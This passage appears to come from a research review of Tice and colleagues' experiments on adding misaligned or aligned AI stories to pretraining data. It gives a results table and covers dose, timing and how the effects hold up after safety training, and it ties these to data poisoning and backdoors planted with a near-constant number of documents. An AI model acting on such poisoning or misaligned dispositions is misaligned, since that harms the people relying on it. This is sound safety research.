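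| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus about 1% misaligned AI stories | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus about 1% aligned AI stories | 9% | 6% |

Pretraining text can clearly shift a broad disposition, since the aligned documents had a large effect even on questions they didn't cover. The misaligned documents are the closer analogue of poisoning, but they had a much weaker effect. They raised the rate of misaligned answers only from 45% to 51%, and not at all on questions without matching documents. Each question had two options, so a model choosing at random would give the misaligned answer half the time. The rise may therefore mean that the model lost a slight preference for the aligned option, not that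 it came to prefer the misaligned one. Tice and colleagues trained one model of each kind, so it is unknown how much results vary randomly between runs.

The experiment used about 2,780 misaligned documents per question, or around 7.4 million in total, far more than 250. It therefore can't show whether a few hundred or a few thousand documents would have any effect, although the weak response to millions makes a large effect from a few hundred less likely.

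The rest of the corpus was not neutral either. The filter that removed discussion of AI and negative portrayals of other intelligent beings flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, about nine times as many tokens as Tice and colleagues added. A new document about how AI systems behave has to compete with all of this, much as the texts favouring one company probably did in Graf and colleagues' experiments.

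Tice and colleagues also added 500 million tokens of the documents late in training, at different shares. One version mixed them into the last 50 billion tokens of training, a share of about 1%. Another included them in an extra billion tokens at the very end, a share of 50%. The later, more concentrated dose generally changed the base model more. But the share and the timing changed together, and late examples can have more effect because little training follows them.

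The total amount of text was a poor guide to the lasting effect. After the same instruction and safety training, models that had received aligned documents throughout pretraining chose the misaligned option 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for those that had received about a tenth as much text, all at the end. The model given misaligned documents throughout pretraining ended up less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove. Some late doses of misaligned documents did leave a lasting increase in misalignment.

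None of these runs kept a fixed set of documents while the corpus grew. Tice and colleagues cite the finding that a backdoor takes a near-constant number of poisoned documents, and they list as an open question whether a fixed amount of text is also enough to influence a model's alignment.
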